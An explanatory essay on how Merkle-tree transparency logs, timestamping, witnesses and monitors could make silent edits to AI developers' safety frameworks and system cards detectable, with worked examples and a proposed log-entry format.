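     a    b  c    d
```

The two prefixes distinguish files from inner nodes. Without them, AB would be H(A ‖ B), and someone could present the 64 bytes of A ‖ B as a document whose hash is AB. Doing the same with C ‖ D would produce a log of two meaningless entries with the same root as the log of four frameworks. With the prefixes, the input for a file always starts with 00 and the input for an inner node with 01, so the inputs always differ and could only produce the same hash through a collision.

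### Proving that version c is in the log

A customer has a copy of c and knows the root. To prove that c is the third entry, the operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of two hashes, D and AB. The customer's software does the rest:

1. It computes C from the customer's own copy of c.
2. It combines C with D to get CD.
3. It combines AB with CD to get a root.
4. It compares the result with the published root.

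The customer does not need to see a, b or d.

Suppose the company regrets its promise and persuades the operator to replace the file with a softened version, c\*, that has "may" in place of "will". The swap changes C, which in turn changes CD and the root. Anyone who kept the old root will see that the new one doesn't match it.

The operator could try to keep the old root and invent a proof for c\*, sending made-up hashes X and Y in place of D and AB. With C\* as the hash of the softened file, the proof would have to satisfy:

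> H(01 ‖ Y ‖ H(01 ‖ C\* ‖ X)) = H(01 ‖ AB ‖ CD)

If the two outer inputs differ, the operator has found a collision. If they are the same, Y is AB and H(01 ‖ C\* ‖ X) is CD. Repeating the argument one level down gives C\* = C, and repeating it once more gives c\* = c, which contradicts the edit. Making a false proof is therefore at least as hard as finding a collision.

An inclusion proof does not show that c is still the company's policy. The proof for c remains valid after the company enters d, so the company could give a customer a valid proof for a framework it had already replaced. This kind of tree also has no short proof that a file is absent, so someone has to go through the later entries to learn whether there is a later version.

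### Proving that the log has only grown

In June the company enters two more versions, e and f. The rule in RFC 9162 is to split the list at the largest power of two smaller than the number of entries. Six entries split into four and two:

```
             new root
            /        \
       old root       EF
       /     \       /  \
     AB       CD    E    F
```

The old root, of the four-entry log, reappears whole inside the new tree. A reader who kept it in April needs just one more hash, EF, to check that the log has only grown:

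> new root = H(01 ‖ old root ‖ EF)

That one hash is the consistency proof from size four to size six. If the formula gives the root that the operator published in June, the first four entries are the same as they were in April.

If the operator had swapped in c\* before adding e and f, the first half of the June tree would have a different root from the one the reader kept. The operator would then need a substitute for EF that, when hashed with the old root, still gave the June root. With any substitute, the input would differ from the one that produced the June root, so a match would again be a collision.

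The proof is this short because four is a power of two. A reader whose last root dates from March, when the log had three entries, would need four hashes: C, D, AB and EF. The three-entry root was H(01 ‖ AB ‖ C), so the reader can rebuild it from AB and C, then add D and EF to compute the June root. In Laurie and colleagues' seven-entry example, the proof takes four hashes from three entries, one from four entries, and three from six entries.

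Doubling the number of entries adds only about one hash to a proof, so proofs grow slowly. An inclusion proof for a million entries needs at most 20 hashes (2^20 is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with 32-byte hashes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of tree to log the actions of AI agents and reports measured inclusion proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes, as expected for a log of that size.

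A log of safety documents alone would hardly need short proofs. The hashes of all 43 framework versions and re-uploaded files in Zhu's collection would take 1,376 bytes, so a reader could download the whole list and recompute the root. Short proofs would matter more if developers also logged every evaluation result, or if they shared a log with millions of entries of other kinds.

### Tree heads and dates

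To give the root a date and an author, the operator signs it together with the number of entries and the current time, producing a tree head. Under RFC 9162, each tree head must have a later timestamp than the one before, and no tree head may be dated earlier than the newest entry it covers. If nobody submits anything for a while, which could happen for days in a log of safety documents, the operator has to sign the same root again with a new timestamp. If the heads of 15 April and 20 May cover the same four entries, the operator added nothing between those dates.

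When the operator receives a submission, it first returns a signed receipt that commits it to adding the entry to the tree within a period it has fixed in advance. If the entry is still missing after that period, the receipt is evidence against the operator. The delay also means that entries may be slightly out of order. RFC 9162 does not require entries to be in strict timestamp order, which hardly matters for unrelated certificates, but the order is important for successive versions of a promise. Bayer and colleagues considered linking each entry directly to the next the most straightforward way to record an exact sequence. A log of safety documents could do this by including the previous version's hash in each new entry.

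A tree head dated 15 April that covers c shows that c existed by that date, but not when the company wrote it. Haber and Stornetta warned that if any time can pass between writing a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document. A developer could finish a worrying evaluation in January, log the report in June and call the results recent, and nobody could disprove that from the tree heads.

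Bayer and colleagues explain that to show a document existed *before* a certain moment, its owner has to cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe, such as the publication of a root. To show that a document dates from *after* a certain moment, it has to include something nobody could have predicted earlier. A system card that quotes the previous day's tree head could not have been finished a month ago, although most of its text could still be old.

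The log also exposes the false date, which a signature alone could not do. Suppose the company signs the softened framework in June and dates it 1 March. If the operator adds the file as a new entry, no tree head from before June will cover it. To make it look like a March entry, the operator would have to insert it among the old entries or replace c with it. Either change would make the log inconsistent with the April head.

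The operator could also produce a new head in June and give it a March timestamp. The operator's signature would not prevent this, because it chooses the timestamp it signs. But the false head would include an entry missing from the genuine April head, so no consistency proof could connect the two. A timestamp is therefore reliable only if outsiders held that head, or a later one, at the time.

Backdating also fails for a more practical reason if the company logs documents routinely. Haber and Stornetta imagined a company that stamps all its records on the day it creates them, before anyone knows which will turn out to be incriminating. By the time the company learns which sentence it would like to change, the original has already been stamped. For example, a developer logging a 300-page system card in March 2026 could not have known which line a reporter would ask about a year later.

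### Linked timestamping, Git and blockchains

In Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamping scheme, a client sends a document's hash to a timestamping service. The service returns a signed certificate containing a sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the hash and information from the previous certificate. After handling the next request, the service tells the first client who made it. Someone who doubts the date can ask that next client for its certificate, which must include the first client's hash, and then continue with later clients. To pass off a false date, the service would have to fabricate a chain longer than the doubter is willing to check.

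The later version by Bayer and colleagues requires less of the clients. The service combines many hashes in a tree and prints the root in a newspaper, and libraries in many places keep copies. A company called Surety put the idea into practice in 1995, according to *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts. The post includes photographs from 2018 of Haber holding the New York Times with the current hash circled in red.

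Timestamping lets clients keep their documents private, and the 1991 scheme spreads the evidence among them, but there is no public list of entries. The made-up company could timestamp both the "will" and the "may" version on 1 March, keep both certificates private and later produce whichever one suited it, with a correct date. A transparency log would make both entries visible to everyone from the start, even if it showed only their hashes.

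Git, the program most software developers use to track versions of their code, also links its history with hashes. Each saved version, or commit, includes the hash of the one before it. If a company kept its frameworks in a public Git repository, people could read the texts themselves and see what changed between any two versions, which a log of hashes would not let them do.

The owner of a Git repository can rewrite its history and publish the new version in place of the old one. People who had downloaded the repository earlier could detect the change, because their last commit would no longer be part of the published history, but a newcomer would see no sign of it. Commit dates come from the author's own computer, and the author can set them to anything. Git was also built on SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have produced two different PDFs with the same hash, though newer repositories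 can use SHA-256. Git has no routine in which the owner regularly signs a dated summary of the whole history for outsiders to keep. If it had one, and outsiders kept the summaries, a repository would do much of what a transparency log does.

Blockchains come from the same line of work, and the paper that introduced Bitcoin cites both of the timestamping papers. A blockchain is also a chain of hashed entries, but many computers hold copies and follow common rules to decide which chain to accept, so they agree on a history that no single operator controls. Rewriting an old Bitcoin entry requires outpacing the computing power of the rest of the network, whereas the operator of an ordinary log can rebuild its whole tree in moments.

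In exchange, users pay fees and wait for the network to agree on each new block, and they still have to work out who submitted an entry. An operator can get much of the benefit more cheaply by writing one tree head to a blockchain each day, much as Surety used a newspaper. Neither method shows whether a system card's test results are correct, because a blockchain preserves false and true numbers alike.

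### What the proofs assume

The proofs hold only if someone outside the operator's control kept an earlier tree head, the hash function still resists collisions, and the private keys have stayed secret.

A rebuilt tree passes every internal check, so detecting altered entries requires a tree head kept from before the change. Zhang's log runs on the user's own computer, and Zhang acknowledges that an administrator of that computer could stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Only a root stored elsewhere would expose the change. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering with any log goes undetected if nobody examines it, and they assume at least one honest auditor. Auditors also have to compare tree heads with one another, because an operator might show different histories to different people.

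If a company had two files with the same hash, every proof for one would also work for the other. Haber and Stornetta observed that a forger needs both files to be meaningful. They estimated that only about one in 128^N strings of N bytes is acceptable English, which should make the forger's search much harder. This would give a plain-text framework some protection, but it would protect a PDF much less, because a PDF can contain data that no page displays.

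They also noted that timestamps rely more on the hash procedure than payments do. If someone breaks the procedure, old payments remain valid, but all earlier timestamps come into question.

Signature schemes can fail too. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

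The statement names no algorithms, so it does not show whether any particular log is affected. Engineers have looked for more detail in an advisory that the US National Security Agency published three days earlier. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from its list of algorithms to check that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many systems use for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list, because the agency's earlier guidance already called for larger curves and long RSA keys. Hurst concluded that the public wording could not settle the matter.

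If a log's signature scheme failed or someone stole the operator's key, an outsider could issue false tree heads in the operator's name. A reader with no earlier head could not tell them from real ones. The operator could also claim that a genuine head was forged, which would make it harder to prove that the operator had cheated.

Old entries would be safer. A forged signature does not make c\* fit the April root, because whether it fits depends only on the hashes. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that the links in their chain fix the order of events without signatures. A root printed in a newspaper in April would still be good evidence in December, even if someone could forge the operator's signature by then.

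A log can also help signatures on its documents remain useful as evidence after someone learns to forge them. Suppose the made-up company signed c in March, the log recorded the file and the signature together, and somebody learned to forge such signatures in December. A signature that first appeared in December would prove little, but Bayer and colleagues argue that the logged one would still count because it dates from a time when only the company could have made it.

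Hash algorithms also need to be replaced eventually. Under RFC 9162, an operator sets the hash algorithm when it opens a log and can't change it later, so switching means starting a new log. The operator stops accepting entries in the old log, publishes a final tree head, and can then destroy its signing key. To carry the old dates over, someone has to enter the old records in the new log before the old algorithm is broken.

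Haber and Stornetta first suggested renewing only the timestamp certificates, a mistake they corrected a year later with Bayer. If the old hash function is broken, a certificate that contains only an old hash no longer identifies a single document, so the renewal has to cover the document too. A log that stored only hashes therefore could not be renewed from its own contents. In such a log, only someone who had saved the withdrawn versions of Anthropic's compliance framework could renew their entries.

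## Who would notice: web archives, watchdogs, monitors and witnesses

Even without a transparency log, outsiders caught the silent changes described so far. Forlini worked from archived copies of the Astra launch post, and Zhu compared old frameworks with new ones. Bloggers were sometimes faster. After OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz told readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the incomplete changelog, long before Zhu counted its omissions. If a few attentive people can do this with public tools, what would a log add?

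### Web archives and policy trackers

The Internet Archive, an American nonprofit, has saved copies of public web pages since 1996, and anyone can read them through its Wayback Machine. Its software visits some pages many times a day and others a few times a year, and anyone can ask the archive to save a page immediately. Zhu took fourteen files from the archive, which supplied at least one version in every comparison where a developer had replaced a file under the same label. Without the archive, Zhu would have had neither version of Meta's framework, the one with the words "match or" or the one without them.

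The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, runs a tracker called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it made to the Biden White House in 2023. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. Watchtower also covers companies' conduct. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes how Google updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini model in February 2026. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google pointed to those of an older model. Comparing two versions of a document would not have revealed this. Neither Zhu nor Gallagher says how often Watchtower captures the documents.

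ConductAtlas is a subscription service with a free archive. According to its page *How the archive is captured and verified*, it fetches each tracked document daily, using an automated browser where a page needs one, and computes a SHA-256 hash. If the hash differs from the last one, it compares the texts. It saves each new version with the time, the address and the server's response, and links to a Wayback Machine copy where possible. It uses Anthropic's Claude models to rate how serious each provision is for users.

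In autumn 2026 ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covered 59 AI platforms, including 17 documents from OpenAI and 8 from Anthropic. Most of the changes it had recently found were to customer terms. For example, Mistral AI had narrowed the circumstances in which customers could object to new terms, and Cursor, a coding tool, had removed a statement that it did not sell personal data for certain kinds of advertising.

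None of these organisations needs a developer's cooperation, which is their main advantage over a log that depends on developers' submissions. An archive can copy a launch post that nobody thought of as a safety document, and it can keep copying a company's pages after the company no longer wants to be monitored.

### What outside copies miss

A web archive misses any edit that a company makes and reverses between two captures. If a version is online for six hours, starting at a random time of day, a daily capture has a one in four chance of saving it, and a capture every twelve hours has a one in two chance. Forlini had several copies of the Astra post to compare, but a smaller developer's framework probably attracts fewer captures.

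Crawlers cannot reach some documents. Zhu got one file from a gated portal and never retrieved the three withdrawn versions of Anthropic's compliance framework. Site owners can also block the Internet Archive's crawler or ask the archive to remove old copies. In October 2024 attackers forced the archive offline for several days, and when it came back, visitors could at first read old pages but not save new ones.

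A tracker can also watch the wrong page. When ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card on 7 September 2026, it compared the fourteen sentences on OpenAI's summary page. The full card is a separate PDF of dozens of pages, and OpenAI could edit the PDF without changing the summary. ConductAtlas' *Preparedness Framework (Updated April 15, 2025)* has a similar weakness, because the archived "clause" is a single line on an OpenAI web page giving the framework's title and date. Google DeepMind had one document on the list of AI platforms, marked "Monitoring pending".

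A publisher can dispute an outsider's copy. An encrypted connection lets a browser verify that a page came from the company's server, but it leaves no signature that the browser's owner could show to anyone else. Hashing the page afterwards does not help, because a hash does not show who created a file. The company could say that the archive had saved a half-loaded page or a test version. In 2017 researchers at the University of Washington showed that outsiders could change how some pages in the Wayback Machine appeared, because a saved page sometimes loads missing pieces from the live web.

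An archived copy can still be persuasive in these disputes. US courts have accepted Wayback Machine copies when an Internet Archive employee explained under oath how the archive makes them, and OpenAI explained its Astra edits instead of denying them. But a log entry signed by the developer would leave much less room for dispute.

Readers also have to place a good deal of trust in those who keep outside records. ConductAtlas calls its archive "append-only" and promises not to alter or delete records. It publishes a hash for each capture, but its methods description does not mention a signed tree head that would let readers check this promise for the whole archive.

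### Telling material edits from layout

The ConductAtlas alert of 7 September concerned the "Keep reading" list at the foot of the GPT-5 page. Links to two newer posts had replaced links to a post about a security incident at Hugging Face and a post about Astra's safeguards. The sentence about biological risk had not changed. Two days later, ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reported that the page's heading had disappeared and that the list had changed again. On 10 September, another ConductAtlas *Change record* (2026) reported that the heading was back in a different format. ConductAtlas rated all three changes as low severity, which seems right, but a subscriber who opened all three alerts would have learned nothing about the safety of GPT-5.

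Some alerts were wrong. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) withdraws a 27 August alert about the same card. ConductAtlas had improved its extractor, the program that picks a document's text out of a web page, and the new version found the same text in both saved copies. It withdrew a 4 September alert about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework for the same reason. To its credit, ConductAtlas corrected the record publicly, but both alerts had stood for more than a month. The correction about the card is number 1,096, so ConductAtlas has made many corrections if it numbers them in order.

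A log would remove part of this noise. If developers submitted the document itself and not the web page around it, menus and reading lists would never enter the comparison. Typos, page numbers and re-exported PDFs would remain, and somebody would have to sort them from changed promises. A monitor is a party that reads every new log entry and looks for changes that matter. For AI documents its work would go roughly like this:

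1. Fetch the document and check it against the hash in the log.
2. Extract the text, keeping the original file in case the extraction turns out to be faulty.
3. Match each sentence or commitment with its counterpart in the previous version.
4. Set aside differences in spelling, numbering and layout.
5. Read the rest, and decide whether the company now claims or promises something different.

The fourth step is difficult because a filter can discard important changes. One that ignored short edits would have missed Meta's deletion of "match or". A filter based on location can reasonably ignore a list of recommended posts, but if it ignored every link, it would also miss a footnote changed to point to a weaker policy.

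Redlines give a rough idea of how many changes to a carefully edited document are noise. Zhu counted fifteen differences in Anthropic's redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Six were editorial, such as the new date and version number, and nine produced the five material changes. The proportion of noise is probably much higher on web pages. In July 2026 ConductAtlas counted 27 changes to OpenAI's documents in thirty days.

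Language models could take over much of the sorting. The two models that checked Zhu's coding agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material, though Zhu had already matched up the passages. Models still need supervision. ConductAtlas generated a "medium" severity rating and a long paragraph of regulatory analysis from the one archived line that gives the Preparedness Framework's title and date. Both Zhu and ConductAtlas also used Anthropic's models to help assess documents that include Anthropic's own, so the assessments depend partly on a company being assessed. A monitor could run another developer's model on the same text and have a person review any disagreements.

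### Split views

All of a monitor's work depends on its seeing the same log as everyone else. In a split view, the operator shows different histories to different people.

In the made-up framework example, the log's first two entries, a and b, are the same for everyone. The operator then gives the regulator a log with a third entry, c, in which the company "will" pause training, and gives the public a log with a different third entry, c\*, in which the company "may" do so. As both logs grow, the regulator's consistency proofs all succeed, because they compare each state of the regulator's log with an earlier state of the same log. The public's proofs succeed for the same reason. The company can therefore satisfy the regulator with a promise to pause training and later tell reporters it never made that promise.

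The trick fails once the two sides compare their tree heads. If the heads cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the operator has signed two contradictory statements, and anybody can check the signatures. If the heads cover different numbers of entries, the two sides can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator cannot produce.

An operator can also mislead the public without contradicting itself, by continuing to show them a tree head from March while giving a regulator a newer one. The March head is a genuine earlier state of the log, so a consistency proof connects it to the regulator's head, and only its age shows that later entries are being withheld. Readers therefore need some assurance that a tree head is recent as well as consistent with others.

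Gossip is the routine exchange of tree heads among a log's readers. The first Certificate Transparency specification, from 2013, relied on gossip to expose split views but didn't specify a method. Engineers drafted a gossip protocol at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, but the draft expired in 2018 without becoming a standard. One obstacle was privacy, because a browser that asks other computers about a certificate reveals which website its user has visited, and even an unusual tree head can single out a user. Google settled for a narrower check, in which Chrome compares a sample of the certificates it encounters with Google's own records of the logs.

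Gossip ought to be easier for AI safety documents. Few people would mind others knowing that they had looked up a system card, and a log with a few dozen new entries a year needs few tree heads. A regulator, a newspaper and a hospital could each post the latest root they had seen, a string of 64 characters, on their own websites. They would have to keep doing it, though, and other people would have to look, and such routines tend to lapse when nothing goes wrong.

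### Witnesses, and a case with three of them

A witness is an independent party that checks a log's new tree head against the last one it countersigned, before readers see the new one. The log's operator sends the witness the new head with a consistency proof. If the proof succeeds, the witness signs the head, usually with the current time, and stores it in place of the old one. Readers' software rejects any tree head that lacks a required number of recent countersignatures. The witness does not read the entries, so it needs very little storage and does not have to judge whether a change in wording weakens a claim.

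The right number of countersignatures to require is less obvious. Suppose a log has two honest witnesses, Ada and Ben, and a third, Cleo, who has agreed to sign whatever the operator sends. Readers require two of the three signatures, which sounds like a safe majority.

The operator shows Ada the history with "will" and Ben the history with "may", and each signs the one they see. Neither has done anything wrong, because each history properly extends the last tree head they both signed. Cleo signs both histories, so each now has two signatures, and the regulator and the public both see a valid log.

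If readers require all three signatures, the attack fails, because Ada will not sign the "may" history after signing the "will" history, and Ben will not sign the "will" history. But then the log stops if Cleo refuses to sign or Ben's office loses power. Adding a fourth, honest witness while still requiring only three signatures solves both problems.

| Signatures required | Can one colluding witness make a split view possible? | Can the log continue if one witness stops signing? |
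|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 of 3 | No | No |
| 3 of 4 | No | Yes |

The general rule takes a few lines. Let there be n witnesses, of whom f collude, and let readers require k signatures. Each honest witness can sign only one of two conflicting histories, while each colluder can sign both. The operator can therefore collect at most (n − f) + 2f = n + f signatures, and it needs k for each history. A split view is impossible if:

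> 2k > n + f

For the log to continue when the f colluders refuse to sign, the honest witnesses must be enough by themselves:

> k ≤ n − f

Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f. Tolerating one colluder therefore requires four witnesses and three signatures, and tolerating two requires seven witnesses and five signatures.

Requiring two out of three is still better than nothing. If Ada and Ben publish the tree heads they sign, anyone who compares their lists will find the contradiction. The split view would work for a while, but it would leave signed evidence, which may deter an operator with a reputation to lose.

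Only independent witnesses count in the arithmetic, so the number of names on a list can be misleading. Three charities that depend on the same AI company for funding might have to count as one. Readers also need to use the same list of witnesses and require the same number of them. If the regulator's software relies on one set of witnesses and the public's software relies on another, the operator can satisfy each set with a different history.

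### How certificate logs have failed

Certificate Transparency provides the best available evidence of how append-only transparency logs behave, since Google launched its first log in 2013 and browsers have enforced rules for these logs for years. The logs that browsers rely on follow the 2013 protocol or a newer file-based design, because version 2.0 of the standard was not widely adopted. Certificate Transparency logs have failed repeatedly, mostly by accident.

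Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter, describes one case in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), on his blog agwa.name. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, and computed a root that did not match the one DigiCert had signed for that number of entries. Google's Chrome team and another user of Ayer's software had also seen problems.

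Andrew Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. The hash of that certificate was missing from the tree, so he tried flipping single bits of it and found one of the altered hashes in the tree. The first byte should have been 10110111 but was 10110110. He told the log policy mailing list that he thought the most likely cause was a hardware error from "a cosmic ray or the like".

DigiCert could not repair the log. It could not feasibly find a certificate whose hash matched the faulty value, and correcting the tree to match the entry would have meant signing a second root for the same number of entries, as a cheating operator would. DigiCert made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it.

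Witnesses would probably not have caught this fault. They check consistency proofs, which contain only hashes from the tree, and the tree was consistent with itself even with the wrong bit. Cert Spotter detected the fault because it downloaded the certificates and hashed them again. A log of AI documents would therefore need at least one monitor that recomputes the tree from the files, however many witnesses it had.

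Ayer counted seven earlier log failures, none of which affected web users, because browsers don't rely on any single log. Each certificate carries receipts from several logs (two to five under the 2021 policies), and browsers accept it if enough of those logs were in good standing when they issued the receipts and at least one still is.

A single flipped bit ended DigiCert's Nessie 2024 log in 2023. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2022) announced the retirement of further Yeti logs after database failures, and *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced the retirement of another with "unrecoverable errors". DigiCert shut down another log, CT2, in May 2020 because attackers might have obtained its signing key through flaws in server-management software (DigiCert, 2020). Browsers continued to count CT2's old receipts towards the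 required number, even though an attacker could have forged some.

Browser makers have been strict about small faults. In 2016, Google's own Aviator log added some certificates a few hours after its 24-hour deadline, and the Chrome team had the log frozen. The strictness makes sense because outsiders cannot reliably tell an accident from a deliberate alteration that looks like one.

Each AI document should be entered in at least two logs run by different organisations. If one log failed, its operator could load all the saved documents into a new log within minutes, and the second log would still hold evidence of the earlier dates.

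Someone also has to decide which logs to accept. *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again* (2025), also from Ayer's blog, explains that Chrome normally admits a new log after 30 days of successful monitoring, and that in 2025 a person set the timer to 70 days by mistake. The error was harmless for most users, but it shows that a few people maintain the lists of accepted logs by hand, and no comparable group exists for AI safety documents.

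### Witness networks and messaging apps

Certificate logs did not require witnesses in their first decade, but newer systems for recording software have made more use of them. In Sigsum, a log design for signed software, users choose which witnesses they trust and how many countersignatures they require, and their software enforces the choice. In 2025, people from several transparency projects set up the Witness Network, which circulates lists of logs so that a new log does not have to recruit each witness separately. A log for AI documents could probably use such a network instead of building its own, with little extra work for the witnesses.

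Messaging apps use a related idea called key transparency. When Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, her phone gets Bob's public key from the app company's server. A dishonest company, or someone who hacked its server, could substitute their own key and read the message. To guard against this, the company records users' keys in a directory built like a log, and Bob's phone can check that his entry contains the right key. WhatsApp introduced such a directory in 2023, and Apple added a similar feature to iMessage the same year.

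Since 2024, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has audited WhatsApp's directory. Like a witness, it checks that each update preserves the earlier history and signs the result. The arrangement shows that a very large company will accept an outside check on its records, but a single auditor chosen by the company gives weaker protection than several independent witnesses.

Cloudflare cannot tell whether a key really belongs to Bob, but Bob's phone can, and Bob has every reason to want it checked. Website owners are in the same position with certificates, since they know which ones they ordered and are harmed if somebody obtains a false one. Safety documents have no comparable party with both the knowledge and the motive to check them. The developer knows which promises it changed, but it is the party under scrutiny. A hospital that relied on the old promise has a reason to care,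 but may not know the promise existed. AI documents would therefore depend much more on monitors who read other people's promises for a living or as a public service.

### Who would do the work

Running the log would cost little, and an ordinary laptop could store all of it. Zhu's 43 framework versions and re-uploads span a little under three years, or about 15 a year, and system cards might bring the total to a few dozen a year. Yeti 2022, by comparison, held more than 65 million entries.

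A university, a library, a standards body or the AI companies themselves could run a log. DigiCert already sells certificates and runs logs that record them, and outsiders check its work. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each ran a log and entered their documents in all three, each company's rivals would hold a record of its past promises.

Reading takes far more work. Zhu's comparisons averaged 59 entries per revision. Claude helped with the first pass, but Zhu still judged about a third of the entries individually in the first review. At 15 frameworks a year, this might be a part-time job for one careful person, not counting any 300-page system cards.

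Part-time monitoring is easy to start but hard to sustain. A law school clinic began Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* in 2023, and volunteers later took it over. It checked the terms of 48 generative AI services twice a day, more often than ConductAtlas's usual daily check. Tracking ended on 1 December 2025.

Libraries may be better placed, since they already expect to keep things for decades. *An Automated Data Monitoring Toolkit and the AI Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), from the Public Data Project at Harvard's law library, describes tools that will let people track changes to a US government dataset of their choice. The same staff and software could plausibly handle a few dozen AI documents. The Midas Project and METR already read the frameworks closely, and either could serve as a monitor if someone funded the work.

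The existing archives would remain useful even if every developer joined, because they might have saved a version that a developer left out of the log. Monitors and witnesses could not detect that omission from the log alone.

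## What a log entry would record: proposals for signing documents and identifying models

A transparency log can hold any string of bytes, so its value as evidence in a dispute depends on what people put in it. If a developer entered only the hash of a PDF, the log would show that the file existed by a certain date, but not whose it was, which earlier file it replaced or which model it described.

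Suppose a made-up company, Heron Labs, releases a model called Heron 2 on 9 June 2026. In the system card, the company reports that the model refused 97% of the harmful requests in a test. Two days later it lowers the figure to 91%. In December a hospital that signed a contract on 10 June complains that it relied on the higher figure.

The company could claim that the card never contained the higher figure, but the document hash would disprove this as long as somebody still had the file. It could claim that the file came from someone else, so the entry needs the company's signature. It could dismiss the file as a draft, so the entry needs a version number, the date from which the card applied and a pointer to any entry it replaced. Or it could admit all this and argue that the card described a different model from the one the hospital was using. The entry therefore also has to identify the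 model, which is the hardest part.

### A sample entry and its correction

With those fields, the two Heron 2 entries might look like this (the hashes are shortened):

```
ENTRY 212       added to the log 9 June 2026, 16:02 UTC
issuer          heronlabs.example
subject         heron-2/system-card
version         1.0
document hash   5be1a7...90c4
replaces        nothing
model           Heron 2, configuration 71d0e3...2f8b
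in force from   9 June 2026
changes         first version
copy held by    a university library
signature       a3f96c...d107

ENTRY 219       added to the log 11 June 2026, 09:47 UTC
issuer          heronlabs.example
subject         heron-2/system-card
version         1.1
document hash   c8024f...1be6
replaces        entry 212, hash e67b15...43aa
model           Heron 2, configuration 71d0e3...2f8b
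in force from   11 June 2026
changes         Section 4.2: refusal rate 97% -> 91%. The grader
                had counted 24 blank answers out of 400 as refusals.
copy held by    a university library
signature       09d2be...7c58
```

The log's operator supplies the first line of each entry, and the company supplies and signs the rest. The second entry gives its predecessor's hash as well as its number, because the same entry would have a different number in another log. If the company signed two different successors to entry 212, a monitor would find two entries replacing the same one. The configuration is the same in both entries, so the company is asserting that it corrected the test result and did not change the model.

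The company's signature would cover the changelog in the "changes" field. The log's operator would not check the changelog, but a company that left out a weakened promise would have signed and dated an incomplete account.

### SCITT: signed statements and receipts

Most of these fields could fit into an existing internet standard. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general-purpose log for signed statements about products. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the paper in June 2026 as RFC 9943. It is a Proposed Standard, so it has been through public review and represents a consensus of IETF participants.

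For a system card, the procedure would go like this:

1. The developer puts the card, or its hash, in a signed statement. A header gives the issuer (Heron Labs) and the subject (the Heron 2 system card).
2. The log's operator checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the conditions an entry has to meet.
3. The operator adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
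4. The developer attaches the receipt to the card, and readers can check it without contacting the log.

The operator does not have to understand the statement, which may be encrypted. The operator could still use the registration policy to reject any system card without a "replaces" field or a model identifier. Under the standard, the operator has to enter the policy in the log, so it could not quietly relax these conditions for a favoured company.

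Other organisations can make statements about the same subject, including conflicting ones. If the UK's AI Security Institute tested Heron 2 and got a refusal rate of 85%, it could log that result under the same subject as the company's card. Someone other than the issuer can also submit a signed statement, so a customer who received a signed card could submit it to a log even if the developer never had.

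The issuer chooses the subject field, so Heron Labs could publish a softer card under "heron-2/safety-report", and a monitor that followed only "heron-2/system-card" would miss it. When Anthropic moved its audit commitment from one document to another, the change would have been hard to follow for much the same reason. The standard also lets a later statement with the same issuer and subject supersede an earlier one, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order in the log need not match the order of signing. A "replaces" field would identify which earlier statement a new one supersedes.

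SCITT lets a log's operator decide who has access to it, and anyone with access can check the log. A company could run a compliant log that only its auditors could read, so a scheme for system cards would need a separate rule on public access.

Two of the five authors work at Microsoft, which publishes open-source software for running such a log. The IETF has approved a companion document on how programs communicate with these logs, and it is awaiting publication. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page also lists 39 related documents, many of them about recording the actions of AI agents. Nearly all are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can post and which expire after six months unless renewed. Posting one does not imply IETF endorsement.

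### Confidential results and salted commitments

Developers leave some findings out of their cards because the details could help someone build a weapon. A developer could still log such a finding in a form that nobody else could read until the developer revealed it. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes doing this separately for every field of a record.

Suppose Heron 2 solved 7 of 20 tasks in a confidential test on biological weapons. If the company logged a plain hash of "7", an outsider could hash every number from 0 to 20 and see which one matched. Reilly's formula therefore adds a salt, a random string of at least 128 bits:

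> c = H(field name ‖ 00 ‖ salt ‖ 00 ‖ value)

The company logs the commitment c and keeps the salt and the value secret. To find the value, an outsider would have to try each of the 21 possible values with 2^128 or more salts, which no computer could do. When the company reveals the salt and the 7, anyone can recompute c. The company cannot pretend that the result was 3, because it would need another salt that produced the same c when combined with 3, which would be a collision. The formula includes the field name so that the company cannot pass off the 7 as the result of a different test.

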